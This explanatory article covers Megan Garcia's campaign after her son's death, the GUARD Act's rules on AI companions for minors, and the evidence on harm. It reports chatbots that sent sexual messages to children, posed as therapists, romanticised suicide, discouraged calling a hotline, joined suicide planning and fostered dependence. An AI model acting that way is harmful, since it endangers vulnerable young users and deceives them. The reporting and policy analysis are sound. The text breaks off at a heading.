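# Megan Garcia and federal proposals to restrict AI companions for minors

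## Who is Megan Garcia, and what has she asked Congress to do?

Megan Garcia is a lawyer and mother from Orlando, Florida, who campaigns for federal limits on companion chatbots for children. Her eldest son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, at 14, after months of intimate conversation with chatbots on the app Character.AI. Garcia sued the app's maker that October and testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Since then she has appeared alongside the sponsors of the GUARD Act, the main federal bill on the subject, which would stop companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18.

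A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product that acts as a friend, partner, confidant or character. The think tank ITIF, which argues against the bill in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, describes companions as chatbots that show empathy, ask personal questions and give emotional support. A general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is mostly for tasks such as homework, cover letters and recipes, while Character.AI users pick a character and talk to it for the sake of the conversation.

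In practice people don't keep to these categories. Matthew Raine, who testified on the same day as Garcia, said his family thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. His son Adam first used it for homework, came to confide in it, and died by suicide at 16. *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, includes Raine's account. His account points to a problem for anyone drafting a law on companions, because a general assistant can become a companion without the company relabelling it.

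Estimates of how many teenagers use companions also need careful reading. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, told the senators that three in four teens "are already using" them. When Senator Dick Durbin asked for the figure again, Torney said three in four "have used" them, which would include teenagers who tried one only once. He also said that only 37 percent of parents know, but that figure was about children using AI of any kind.

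### The lawsuit and the bankruptcy

Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and its financial backer, Google. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026) calls the suit the first of its kind. Garcia argued that the chatbots' exchanges with Sewell amounted to grooming and sexual abuse, and that the platform caused his breakdown and death. Other families later also sued, including that of a mother who testified as Jane Doe and said that learning about Garcia gave her the courage to bring her own case.

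The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' messages, but the judge declined to accept that argument in May 2025. According to Garcia's testimony, the company also claimed that the last things Sewell wrote were confidential trade secrets. Her lawyers had read them, but she had not.

A settlement reported in January 2026 ended the case without a verdict, so no jury decided whether the chatbots caused Sewell's death. Dupré writes that shortly after Garcia sued, the news site Futurism searched Character.AI and found a large number of chatbots devoted to suicide. Many advertised skills in "suicide prevention" and then drew users into roleplay that romanticised suicide. One tried to talk the reporters out of contacting a hotline. These findings support Garcia's complaint that the safeguards were poor, but they can't establish what caused Sewell's death.

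On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US company keep operating while it reorganises its debts or sells itself. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reported the next day that the company had been struggling for revenue and faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors. On October 14, a coalition of state attorneys general told the Delaware court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy. The blog post *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that this was a notice reserving the states' rights, and that they have not formally objected to any sale.

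It is unclear who will end up with the chats of the app's millions of users, a question KQED raised in *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). A year earlier, Garcia had complained that the company was using her son's most private data to train its products. She does not appear to have commented publicly on the bankruptcy.

### What she told the Senate

Garcia testified on September 16, 2025, before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which Senator Josh Hawley chairs. She mainly argued that the chatbots did what their makers built them to do. She said the company gave them human mannerisms and a memory that captured a psychological profile of the user, and had them mirror and validate a child's emotions. She said they also posed as romantic partners and licensed psychotherapists. According to Garcia, when Sewell confided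 suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was an AI and that he needed to talk to a person, and the platform had no means of alerting an adult.

Senator Amy Klobuchar asked why a company would send sexual messages to children. Garcia answered that the purpose was engagement. Teenagers are curious about sex, she said, chatbots often bring it up first, and the subject helps keep a child in a conversation that can last four hours.

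Garcia blamed the company, both founders and Google. "They had the technology, they had the research, but they chose not to," she said of the safeguards she thought they could have built. As evidence of the founders' state of mind, she cited their public remarks. By her account, Shazeer had said he wanted to build the thing and launch it as fast as possible, and one founder had joked on podcasts that the product would replace your mom. The first remark is decent evidence of haste. But Garcia made a much stronger charge, that the companies deliberately set out to make children emotionally dependent, and a joke on a podcast doesn't show that.

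When Senator Katie Britt asked each witness for the one thing they most wanted from the companies or from Congress, Garcia named several. She wanted Congress to stop companies from releasing products before testing them properly and making them suitable for children. She also wanted it to force companies to publish their research, so that parents could learn what the companies already know about their products. Finally, she wanted proper age verification to keep anyone under 18 from using chatbots, which she did not think were safe for children in their current form.

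Taken literally, Garcia's request goes further than the GUARD Act, because "chatbots" would include ChatGPT on a school laptop. Torney, answering the same question a minute later, asked for "no AI companions for minors", which is much closer to what the bill proposes. Garcia was speaking off the cuff about products like the one her son had used, so her use of "chatbots" is weak evidence that she wants a broader ban.

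In very short answers to Klobuchar, Garcia also agreed that parents should have a right to know that their child is using a chatbot and whether the conversations suggest danger, and she opposed blocking states from regulating AI. She has since praised California's chatbot law.

### The written answers

Garcia (2025) sets out her proposals most fully in her written answers to questions that Senator Cory Booker sent after the hearing. The answers are in her voice, but her lawyers, Meetali Jain and Matthew Bergman, signed them and presumably drafted some of the legal language.

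Garcia's reply starts with product safety. She says a developer should have to test, before launch, whether its chatbot can facilitate death or violence and whether it poses developmental risks to young people. A company that can't show its chatbot is safe on both counts should not be allowed to launch it. If the chatbot is already on the market, the company should recall it, as it would any other consumer product that hurts people.

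If there is no recall, Garcia wants developers to screen for self-harm the way they already screen for copyrighted material. She argues that companies built tools to detect requests for protected material and block the output because copyright exposes them to legal risk, and that they have no comparable incentive to detect conversations about suicide. She says Character.AI's filter only looks like intervention. It hides a reply with a notice that the message may break the rules, but the child can keep pressing return for new replies until one gets through.

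Garcia says that in a crisis, the developer should flag the danger internally, contact rescue services, and tell a parent at once if the accounts are linked. She concedes that cutting off a conversation abruptly could make a distressed person feel worse, so she argues that the product should never get into such conversations.

Garcia also wants companies to store nothing about a user's mental health, and to stop conversations about self-harm from continuing over several sessions. This creates a tension in the plan, because a system has to remember something to notice that a subject keeps coming back, and somebody has to know who and where the user is to send help. A narrow record kept only for emergencies could probably resolve this, but the answers don't work it out.

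At the hearing, Garcia asked for no access under 18, but the written reply is less strict. In it, products that nobody has independently found safe for children, or that don't meet robust safety guidelines, should verify age by methods that protect privacy and obtain "verifiable parental consents for minor use", so a parent could allow access. Perhaps the lawyers were describing a fallback, or perhaps Garcia would accept either. The difference matters because whether parents should get a say is one of the main disputes over the GUARD Act.

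It is also a little surprising, given how little faith she has in parental controls. She calls them "superficial fixes" that arrive after the company has made all the important design decisions, though she allows that they may be better than nothing. Her examples are concrete:

- Apple's app store listed Character.AI as suitable for children of 12 and over, so a parent who relied on the rating was relying on a bad one.
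- A parent can block YouTube with Google's Family Link, and a children's game from Google's own store can then link straight to it.
- ChatGPT's controls depend on the child agreeing to them, and a child can simply open a second account. When a Washington Post columnist tested the feature with alarming messages, the email alert to the parent took about 24 hours.

Nobody asks drivers to design their own emergency brake, she writes, and parents shouldn't have to childproof a chatbot.

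Finally, she wants Congress to ban forced arbitration clauses, which are terms of service that send disputes to a private process instead of a court. In most states a minor can't make a binding contract, so in her view a ban would largely confirm existing law. But it would spare families a fight over where their case belongs, and it would keep the evidence public. Jane Doe testified that Character.AI pushed her family into arbitration by citing a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15, which capped the company's liability at $100.

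### Her part in the GUARD Act

Garcia testified six weeks before Senator Hawley and his cosponsors introduced the GUARD Act at a press conference on October 28, 2025. The senators argued for the bill with bereaved parents in attendance, according to a release from Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). Garcia was one of those parents, and she spoke. Fox News, in *Mother says AI chatbot encouraged 14-year-old son to commit suicide*, reports her saying that Sewell had become withdrawn and that a chatbot had groomed him for months.

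Garcia was back on April 30, 2026, when the Judiciary Committee approved the bill. More than 400 parents had written to the committee urging it to act, and Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group, lists her among the signers who came to watch. Axios, in *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026), describes a parents' letter, probably the same one, that went to the leaders of both the Judiciary and Commerce committees and called for tough protections. Signing such a letter just before a vote amounts to backing the bill, though it may not mean backing every clause.

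On Thursday, April 30, the committee held a markup, a meeting at which members amend bills and vote on them. Senator Hawley's office says in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the parents "watched as the Committee advanced the bill". The National Parents Union, in *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026), also places Garcia in the room and mentions no testimony. Fox News, however, says in *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* that she "testified Thursday". Its summary of her account of Sewell's death closely matches the hearing record from the previous September, and Fox almost certainly attached that testimony to the wrong day.

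Senators have tied the bill to Garcia more closely than she did in her own statements to the committee. Senator Richard Blumenthal told colleagues that the legislation "directly resulted" from bipartisan work including the hearing with Garcia and other parents, in remarks his office published as *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*. His account of the bill's origins is fair, but it doesn't tell us what she thinks of the text. Her spoken testimony predates the bill, and she never mentions it in her written answers. Her stated reason for campaigning is broader than any one bill. The Daily Caller News Foundation, in *Senators Push Crackdown On AI Chatbots*, quotes her telling the BBC that she knew her own pain and "could just see the writing on the wall".

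The same caution applies to the AI LEAD Act, which neither Garcia's spoken testimony nor her written answers mention by name. The Act, which Durbin described at the September hearing, would let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm that their systems cause. One would expect Garcia to like it, because she had already brought a suit of that general kind and her written answers ask for more legal exposure for developers.

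Garcia has asked for safer design, liability and an age limit, and her argument rests mainly on safer design. She wants children kept off chatbots because the current ones are unsafe, and she wants companies exposed to lawsuits so that they have a reason to build better ones. Character Technologies' bankruptcy weakens the argument for lawsuits, because the threat of damages means less to a company that may not be able to pay them. A test before launch would apply however much money the company had.

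## What would the GUARD Act require, and how did the committee change it?

The GUARD Act relies on an age limit and does not require a test before launch. Companies that offer AI companions, the bill's term for the chatbots it would close to minors, would have to check each user's age and turn away anyone under 18. The bill would also require nearly all public chatbots to display notices that they are machines. It would create two crimes for companies whose chatbots sexually exploit children or push them towards suicide or violence.

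The age limit covers only AI companions, as it did in the introduced version, but some news reports made it sound much wider. A 15-year-old could still use a general chatbot for homework if it doesn't count as a companion. The day before the committee vote, Axios wrote that the bill "would ban chatbots from interacting with kids under 18". After the vote, eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* made much the same mistake. When Senator Hawley announced the bill, The Washington Times (2025) reported him saying that "No AI chatbot companion should be targeted at children" under 18. He correctly referred to companions, but the ban applies whether or not a company targets children.

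The Senate's official print, *GUARD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), shows the introduced version struck through, followed by the reported version. The committee replaced the whole text, so the reported version is the one to read closely.

### What counts as an AI companion

The definition builds on a broader term, "artificial intelligence chatbot," which means any service that takes open-ended input and gives responses that nobody has fully written in advance. The bill excludes a service if its replies are limited to their context and it can't respond on topics outside a narrow purpose.

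An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user, and does so in at least one of two ways:

- It persistently responds in ways that suggest affection or attachment to the user, or it engages in interactions that involve "emotional disclosures" from the user.
- It has a lasting identity, persona or character, and it presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

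A role-play character that tells a teenager it loves him would clearly be covered. It keeps up a relationship, expresses affection and stays in character, and either the affection or the role-play would be enough for it to qualify. A disclaimer that the character is made up wouldn't exempt the company, because the list includes "fictional character."

A general assistant is much harder to classify. Suppose a 16-year-old who uses one for homework types that she is miserable and can't face school. The assistant presents itself as an AI tool, so the wording about characters probably doesn't cover it, though the bill doesn't define "social entity". But she has made an emotional disclosure and the assistant has replied, so whether it is an AI companion depends on whether it is simulating a relationship or an emotional interaction.

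In the definition of an AI companion, "sustained" could apply to both the relationship and the emotional interaction, so that one sympathetic reply and a helpline number would fall outside the definition. If it applies only to the relationship, a single warm exchange might be enough. The first reading is more plausible, because under the second almost every general assistant would be an AI companion, and the committee had just rewritten the bill to take general assistants out of the age checks.

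Even under the narrower reading, it is unclear whether the bill would cover a case like the one Matthew Raine described to the senators, in which his son came to confide in ChatGPT. When an assistant remembers a teenager's troubles and returns to them night after night, their conversations look a lot like a sustained relationship, but the bill sets no threshold for when they become one. It also defines a companion as a kind of product, although the behaviour it describes happens in particular conversations. If an assistant acts as a companion for only some users, the bill doesn't make clear whether it counts as an AI companion for those users or for everyone. If it counts for everyone, millions of adults would have to prove their age.

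A shop's customer-service bot is an even easier case. If it can discuss only orders and returns, it probably isn't a chatbot under the bill. But many shops build their bots on general models, and if a customer can get one to write a poem, the exclusion no longer fits and the shop has to display the notices. The bot still isn't a companion. EFF, a digital-rights group that opposes the bill, argues that a bot may fall within the definition if it tries to empathise with a frustrated customer. An angry message about a lost parcel might be an emotional disclosure, but apologising for the parcel hardly simulates a relationship. EFF's concern is stronger for general assistants.

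Tutoring bots raise a similar question, because some of them have names and personalities. According to K-12 Dive, Hawley told the committee that the bill would not affect schools that use chatbots for education. The reported version does not include such an exemption, but new chatbot laws in Washington State and Oregon do. The bill applies only to companies that make a chatbot "publicly available to end consumers", which may exclude a tool that a school buys under contract. That wording would not exclude a tutoring app that a family downloads at home. Amelia Vance of the Public Interest Privacy Center told K-12 Dive that the position of tutoring tools under bills of this kind is a "gray area".

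The committee reported the bill without a written report, according to the action log on the *GUARD Act* page of Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker. Courts sometimes turn to such reports when a definition is unclear.

### Accounts and age checks

The GUARD Act would require anyone who wanted to use an AI companion to have an account, and the company would have to verify that the person was an adult when they created it. On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing AI companion account, and they could restore an account only after its user passed an age check. Adults who never completed the check would stay locked out too, because the law would require users to show that they were adults rather than require companies to show that they were minors.

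This works well enough for an app like Character.AI, where people come for the characters, but badly for a general assistant. The company has to check ages when accounts open, while the assistant may only start to behave like a companion weeks later. A cautious company could verify every user's age, or it could try to stop the assistant from acting as a companion to users whose age it hasn't checked.

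The bill lists the kinds of evidence that a company may accept:

- a government ID, or another form of identification backed by authentic documents;
- age information from an account at a bank or other financial institution, such as a credit card;
- age information from the user's account for a phone or computer operating system;
- age information from an app store account;
- any other commercially reasonable method that can determine whether a user is an adult.

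Age information from a bank, operating system or app store counts only if it comes from proper identification that the user gave to that business. EFF therefore describes the accepted methods as tied to a user's real-world identity, which is true of the methods the bill names. The last item on the list is open-ended, however, and a company might argue that it covers software that estimates age from a face, provided the process as a whole gives "reasonable certainty".

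Typing in a birth date is not enough by itself to verify a user's age. A company also may not treat someone as an adult because they share an internet address or a device with one, as most children at home do.

Companies would also have to re-verify accounts "periodically", but the bill sets no interval. The purpose is presumably to catch accounts that have changed hands. Under neither version would people have to prove their age afresh, with documents, biometrics or bank details, for each conversation with a companion, although The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that they would have to.

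The data rules are fairly strict. A company may collect only the minimum it needs, must encrypt the data when sending it, and may not sell it or share it with any other entity. It may keep the data no longer than is reasonably necessary to verify the user or "maintain compliance with this Act". That last phrase could let a company keep old records for the next re-check, or to show a prosecutor that it did the previous one. A company may hire an outside firm to run the checks but remains liable for them. The firm can't be based in, or closely affiliated with, a "covered nation", a term from defence law that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

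Once an age check identifies someone as a minor, the company must block that person from every AI companion it offers to the public. The bill makes no exception for parental consent and treats a 17-year-old the same as a seven-year-old. This ban matches what Garcia asked for at the hearing but is stricter than the proposal in her written answers, which would have let a parent consent.

The bill is also stricter in that it bars minors from even safe AI companions. At the committee meeting, Hawley stressed that the bill doesn't ban chatbots and companions altogether and that companies can still offer age-appropriate experiences, according to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. He is right about chatbots in general, but a company that built an AI companion for 12-year-olds and had independent experts confirm that it was safe would still have to keep 12-year-olds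 off it. Garcia's case for an age limit rests largely on how unsafe current products are, yet the bill has no process for approving safer ones for minors.

### Rules for every public chatbot

The notice rules would cover ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. At the start of each conversation, a chatbot would have to state clearly that it is an AI system, not a human. Its maker would have to program it not to claim to be human or answer deceptively when a user asks whether it is. The chatbot could not present itself as a licensed professional, such as a therapist, doctor or lawyer. At the start of each conversation and at "reasonably regular intervals" after that, it would also have to display a notice that it does not provide professional medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that users should consult a licensed professional for such advice.

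The bill would forbid chatbots from posing as psychotherapists, as Garcia said Character.AI's did. The notices only partly address her complaint about how the chatbot responded to Sewell's suicidal thoughts. A standard message at the start of a conversation is a weak response to a child in crisis, and the bill doesn't require a company to show a hotline number, end the conversation or alert an adult.

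The two criminal offences also apply to all public chatbots, not only companions. The first would make it a crime for a company to offer a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, erotically describes or simulates such conduct to them, or gives them erotic visual material. The second would apply if a chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to kill or injure themselves, or to carry out homicide or other imminent violence. Each carries a fine of up to $250,000 per offence, with no prison term.

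A prosecutor would have to prove that the company offered the chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it did these things. The bill doesn't define recklessness, which in American criminal law generally means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A company that had no idea what its chatbot was doing would not be guilty, but one whose staff had read many complaints about sexual messages to 13-year-olds and kept offering the chatbot would be in much more danger of conviction. The Record mentions only knowing conduct, which makes the offences sound harder to prove than they are, while Senator Blumenthal's office correctly gives the standard as "knowingly or recklessly".

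Self-harm cases could still be hard to prove, mainly because of the bill's wording. It would be terrible for a chatbot to keep talking to a despairing teenager or to agree with his despair, but a jury might not find that it had solicited or induced a suicide.

### Who would enforce it

The US Attorney General could sue a company that broke the rules on accounts, age checks, notices or access by minors. A court could order the company to comply, award restitution and impose a civil penalty of up to $250,000 for each violation. The bill treats every violation as separate but doesn't define what counts as one. A popular app could owe far more than it is worth if each unverified account is a violation, but if a faulty age-check system counts as a single violation, the penalty would be negligible for Google.

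State attorneys general could sue over the same rules on behalf of their residents, but only for injunctions, which are court orders to stop a violation or comply with the rules. EFF mistakenly describes the $250,000 fines as enforceable by both federal and state officials.

The bill would not give families a right to sue. If an age check failed to stop a child, the parent would have to persuade a public official to act or sue under another law. This is a major omission for Garcia, who wants developers to face more legal exposure. The AI LEAD Act comes closer to what she wants because it would let people sue AI companies in federal court.

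The bill would not stop states from enforcing laws that are "at least as protective" of chatbot users. A state could therefore go further than Congress, which fits Garcia's opposition to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. It is less clear how the clause would apply to laws that take a different approach, such as Washington's new law. According to K-12 Dive, that law requires companies to tell minors that the chatbot isn't human and to take reasonable measures against sexual content and prolonged emotional relationships. It restricts minors' access less than the GUARD Act would but arguably demands more of how the product behaves, and the clause gives no method for comparing the two. This may matter little in practice, because a company that kept all minors off its companions would have little trouble obeying Washington's rules as well.

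The law would take effect 180 days after enactment.

### What the committee changed

| | Introduced version | Reported version |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age checks | Every chatbot | AI companions only |
| Definition of AI companion | Gives human-like responses and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, through affection, emotional disclosures or a lasting character |
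| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Self-harm and violence offence | Covered users of any age | Covers minors only |
| Attorney General's rules | Any that are necessary to carry out the Act | None that add requirements the Act doesn't expressly authorise |

The change to the age checks would affect the most people. Under the bill as introduced, even an adult who used a chatbot only to edit cover letters would have had their account frozen until they proved their age.

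The new definition of a companion is narrower in most respects, but it now depends on how the chatbot behaves rather than what the company designed it to do. Under the old wording, the maker of a general assistant could argue that it had built a tool for work and study. The change suits Raine's complaint about ChatGPT fairly well, though it makes it harder for a company to know whether the definition covers its product before anyone has used it.

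The committee also narrowed the offence on sexual content. The introduced version made it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it "poses a risk" of soliciting minors into sexual conduct. Nearly any general model poses some such risk, and its developers know it, so the old offence could have applied to most of the industry. The reported version applies only if the chatbot does what the law forbids. The committee also limited the offences to people who make a chatbot publicly available, removing liability for designing or developing one.

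Higher penalties partly offset these cuts, but the committee also deleted a clause that would have let the Attorney General issue subpoenas and compel testimony in investigations under the Act. Under the new limit on rulemaking, no future Attorney General could use the Act to require the safety tests Garcia wants, because the Act doesn't authorise them. The committee also added a severability clause, which would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part, such as the age checks.

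The committee adopted the amendment during its meeting and released the text only afterwards, according to Roll Call, which probably explains why K-12 Dive and The Record still gave the maximum fine as $100,000 after the vote. Medill News Service (2026) correctly reported that the bill would not fully ban chatbots for children, but it also wrote that all chatbots would have to verify a user's age, which had been true until that meeting. The House version, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also keeps the old terms and would still require age checks for every chatbot.

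## Would the ban protect minors, and at what cost?

The GUARD Act would probably protect some minors, mainly those who use apps built around characters. There is good evidence that chatbots have responded badly to children in distress, but much weaker evidence on how often they cause lasting harm. A ban would also burden adults, as well as teenagers who use companions without trouble.

### The evidence of harm

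Mitchell Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, testified on the same day as Garcia and argued mainly from what psychologists already know about adolescence. *Written Testimony of Mitchell J. Prinstein* (2025) explains that the parts of the brain that crave attention and approval mature rapidly at puberty, while the part that restrains impulses isn't fully mature until the mid-20s. This makes a chatbot that constantly agrees especially attractive to a teenager. Prinstein worries about a cycle in which a teenager who finds friendship hard retreats to a chatbot, gets less practice with people, and then finds friendship even harder.

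The cycle is plausible, but Prinstein had little direct evidence for it. He told senators that research on adolescents consistently links AI companionship with loneliness and worse mental health, but the work he cited was an unpublished manuscript about young adults. He acknowledged that some studies of adults found that companions reduce loneliness in the short term, while others that followed people over time found that they make it worse. He disclosed that he was using preprints and preliminary data, and argued that Congress shouldn't wait for long-term studies. His recommendations included independent testing before release, protective default settings and a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals, but not a ban on minors using AI companions.

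Common Sense Media did want minors kept off AI companions. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) reports that 72 percent of teenagers had used them and that more than half used them regularly. The figures come from a survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, which Prinstein also cited, so the two witnesses' estimates aren't independent. Torney counts ChatGPT as a companion when somebody uses it for emotional support, so the share of teenagers who would lose access under the bill may be well below 72 percent. Reassuringly, the survey also found that most of the teenagers preferred talking to people and that only 6 percent spent more time with AI companions than with friends, according to Dazed.

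The group's product tests are more worrying. Staff posed as 14-year-olds on Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram and WhatsApp, and it gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations with clear self-harm content. It also joined in planning a suicide with test accounts. Torney says The Washington Post independently corroborated many of the results. By November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) was reporting that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but still missed signs of common mental health conditions.

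In October 2026, Common Sense Media published its largest test of a single product. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, compares the chatbot before and after the launch. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, including 201 that psychiatrists had decided in advance called for a hotline, a professional or some other medical resource.

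| Share of replies to those 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any of the three resources | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk", but its test results were mixed. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay and did not directly facilitate suicide or self-harm, but it still talked like a friend. When a tester said friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

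Testers also held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI then explained that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some had been linked for less time than that, so they are weak evidence that alerts fail, but others had been linked for longer and still sent none. OpenAI also said the testing didn't reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen mode may not explain the differences.

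The largest study of AI companions and loneliness is a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Gallup's researchers said they couldn't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link. Many of the respondents were adults, who could still use AI companions under the bill.

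The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study in *Psychological Science* that tracked more than 2,000 people for a year and found that talking to a chatbot didn't make them less lonely. Tracking the same people over time gives better evidence than a single survey because it helps show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. People who choose to use chatbots may still differ from those who don't.

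Court cases can show what a chatbot said to a particular child, but not what would have happened without it. Product tests show how a chatbot responds to a child in danger, but the testers are adults posing as children and following a script. This evidence isn't enough to estimate how many minors AI companions harm, or how many a ban would save. Some conduct, such as a company's chatbot having sexual conversations with a 13-year-old, is objectionable even without a study of long-term outcomes.

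### Would it have helped the children in the lawsuits?

The bill fits Sewell Setzer's case best. Character.AI's fictional characters would almost certainly count as AI companions, so an effective age check would have kept him out. The bill would also have prohibited the chatbot from claiming to be a licensed psychotherapist, and its offence on sexual content might have applied to the messages Garcia described. But if he had got past the age check, the bill would not have required the company to alert his mother or direct him to help.

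Two other families sued in Texas in December 2024. One said that a Character.AI chatbot had told their 17-year-old son, who was upset about limits on his screen time, that it could understand why some children kill their parents. The other said that the app had exposed their daughter to sexualised conversations from the age of nine. The age limit would have covered both children. The sexual-content offence might fit the girl's case, but the violence offence fits the boy's poorly, because expressing understanding of a killing isn't clearly the same as soliciting one.

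Adam Raine's case is much harder to judge. He used ChatGPT, and the age limit would have applied only if ChatGPT counted as an AI companion. He presumably knew he was talking to an AI, so a notice saying so would have given him no new information. His family alleges in their complaint that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. That could help a prosecutor prove recklessness, but not that the chatbot induced his suicide. Torney complained that OpenAI had no system for noticing the pattern and contacting the family, even though Adam had a paid account. The bill wouldn't require such a system.

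Character.AI adopted its own age limit before Congress acted. On October 29, 2025, a day after the senators introduced the bill, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower. Minors could still make videos and stories with its characters. The company said it would combine its own age-estimation model with outside verification tools to identify minors.

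The announcement shows that a company built around companions could separate open-ended chat from its other features. It doesn't show how many minors the company kept out, and OpenAI's experience is a reason for doubt. OpenAI also says it estimates age from how people use their accounts. The institute's testers registered as 19-year-olds, discussed middle school over seven days and about 1,000 prompts, and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies but never moved the accounts into teen mode. The GUARD Act would address that gap by barring companies from relying on a typed-in birth date.

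### The objections

**Privacy and exclusion.** In its first analysis, of the bill as introduced, EFF objected that nearly every chatbot user would have to prove their age. The amendment largely met that complaint, and a company that relies on a bank's or app store's age information might never see the user's ID. In its second analysis, EFF replied that millions of Americans lack a current government ID or an account at a major bank, and that others would avoid chatbots because they don't want to link their identity to what they say.

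The bill limits how companies collect and share data, but these limits don't prevent breaches, and people tell companions unusually private things. Requiring companies to re-verify accounts adds to the risk because, as EFF pointed out in its first analysis, a company must either keep the evidence or collect it again. EFF also complained in that analysis that the bill gave users no way to appeal a mistaken age check, and the committee didn't add one.

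The reported version of the bill gives parents no way to open an account for a child. ITIF objects that a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old can differ greatly in maturity, as can two 16-year-olds, and that parents are better placed than Congress to judge. EFF gives the example of a parent deployed in the military who sets up an AI storyteller for a younger child. It says such families would face "significant hurdles", which if anything understates the problem. Some families would probably share a parent's account, though, since the bill doesn't punish parents for doing so.

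Supporters reply that parental choice hasn't protected many children so far. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* says parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. That is a good argument against relying on parental controls alone, but a weaker one for overruling a parent who has looked into a product and wants their 17-year-old to have it.

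Critics first warned that teenagers would lose homework help and search tools, and The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill barring children AI chatbots* repeated the complaint about homework after the committee vote. The amended bill's new definition mostly resolves this, but ITIF still wrongly describes the bill as "a ban to keep them off chatbots entirely".

The ban would take away companions that some minors use to practise social skills, get advice or have fun. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports on a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four countries. Of those surveyed, 51 percent said it was easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37 percent for psychologists. This explains the appeal of chatbots, but it doesn't show that the conversations help.

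Torney calls the idea that refusing to discuss mental health with teenagers could harm them "false and cynical", which seems too strong. Chatbots' poor performance in his tests is a reason not to rely on them, but it doesn't show how many lonely teenagers would talk to a friend or parent if the chatbots were gone, and how many would talk to nobody.

EFF argues that because the ban's terms are vague and a mistake could cost $250,000 per violation, companies unsure whether they offer an AI companion will block minors from more than the law requires. EFF overstates who could impose those fines, but the federal penalty alone could frighten a small developer.

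The narrower definition should reduce over-blocking, but for general assistants I doubt that it would end it.

A company that can't predict when its assistant will seem like a friend can easily avoid the problem by excluding everyone under 18. Some supporters wouldn't mind, including the Youth AI Safety Institute, which wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent testers have confirmed that its protections work.

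ITIF says young people can easily get around many age checks. If only the careful companies comply, a ban could push minors towards worse products. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, offered AI companions but had weak safeguards and was poor at identifying users under 18.

Grok also illustrates the supporters' reply, because its maker is a large American company that the Attorney General could sue. The law would therefore put pressure on the kind of product that critics fear minors would move to. It would do much less about an obscure foreign app, or a model that a teenager downloads and runs at home. It is unknown how many teenagers would go that far, but those most attached to a companion have the strongest reason to try, and they may also be the most vulnerable.

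### The First Amendment

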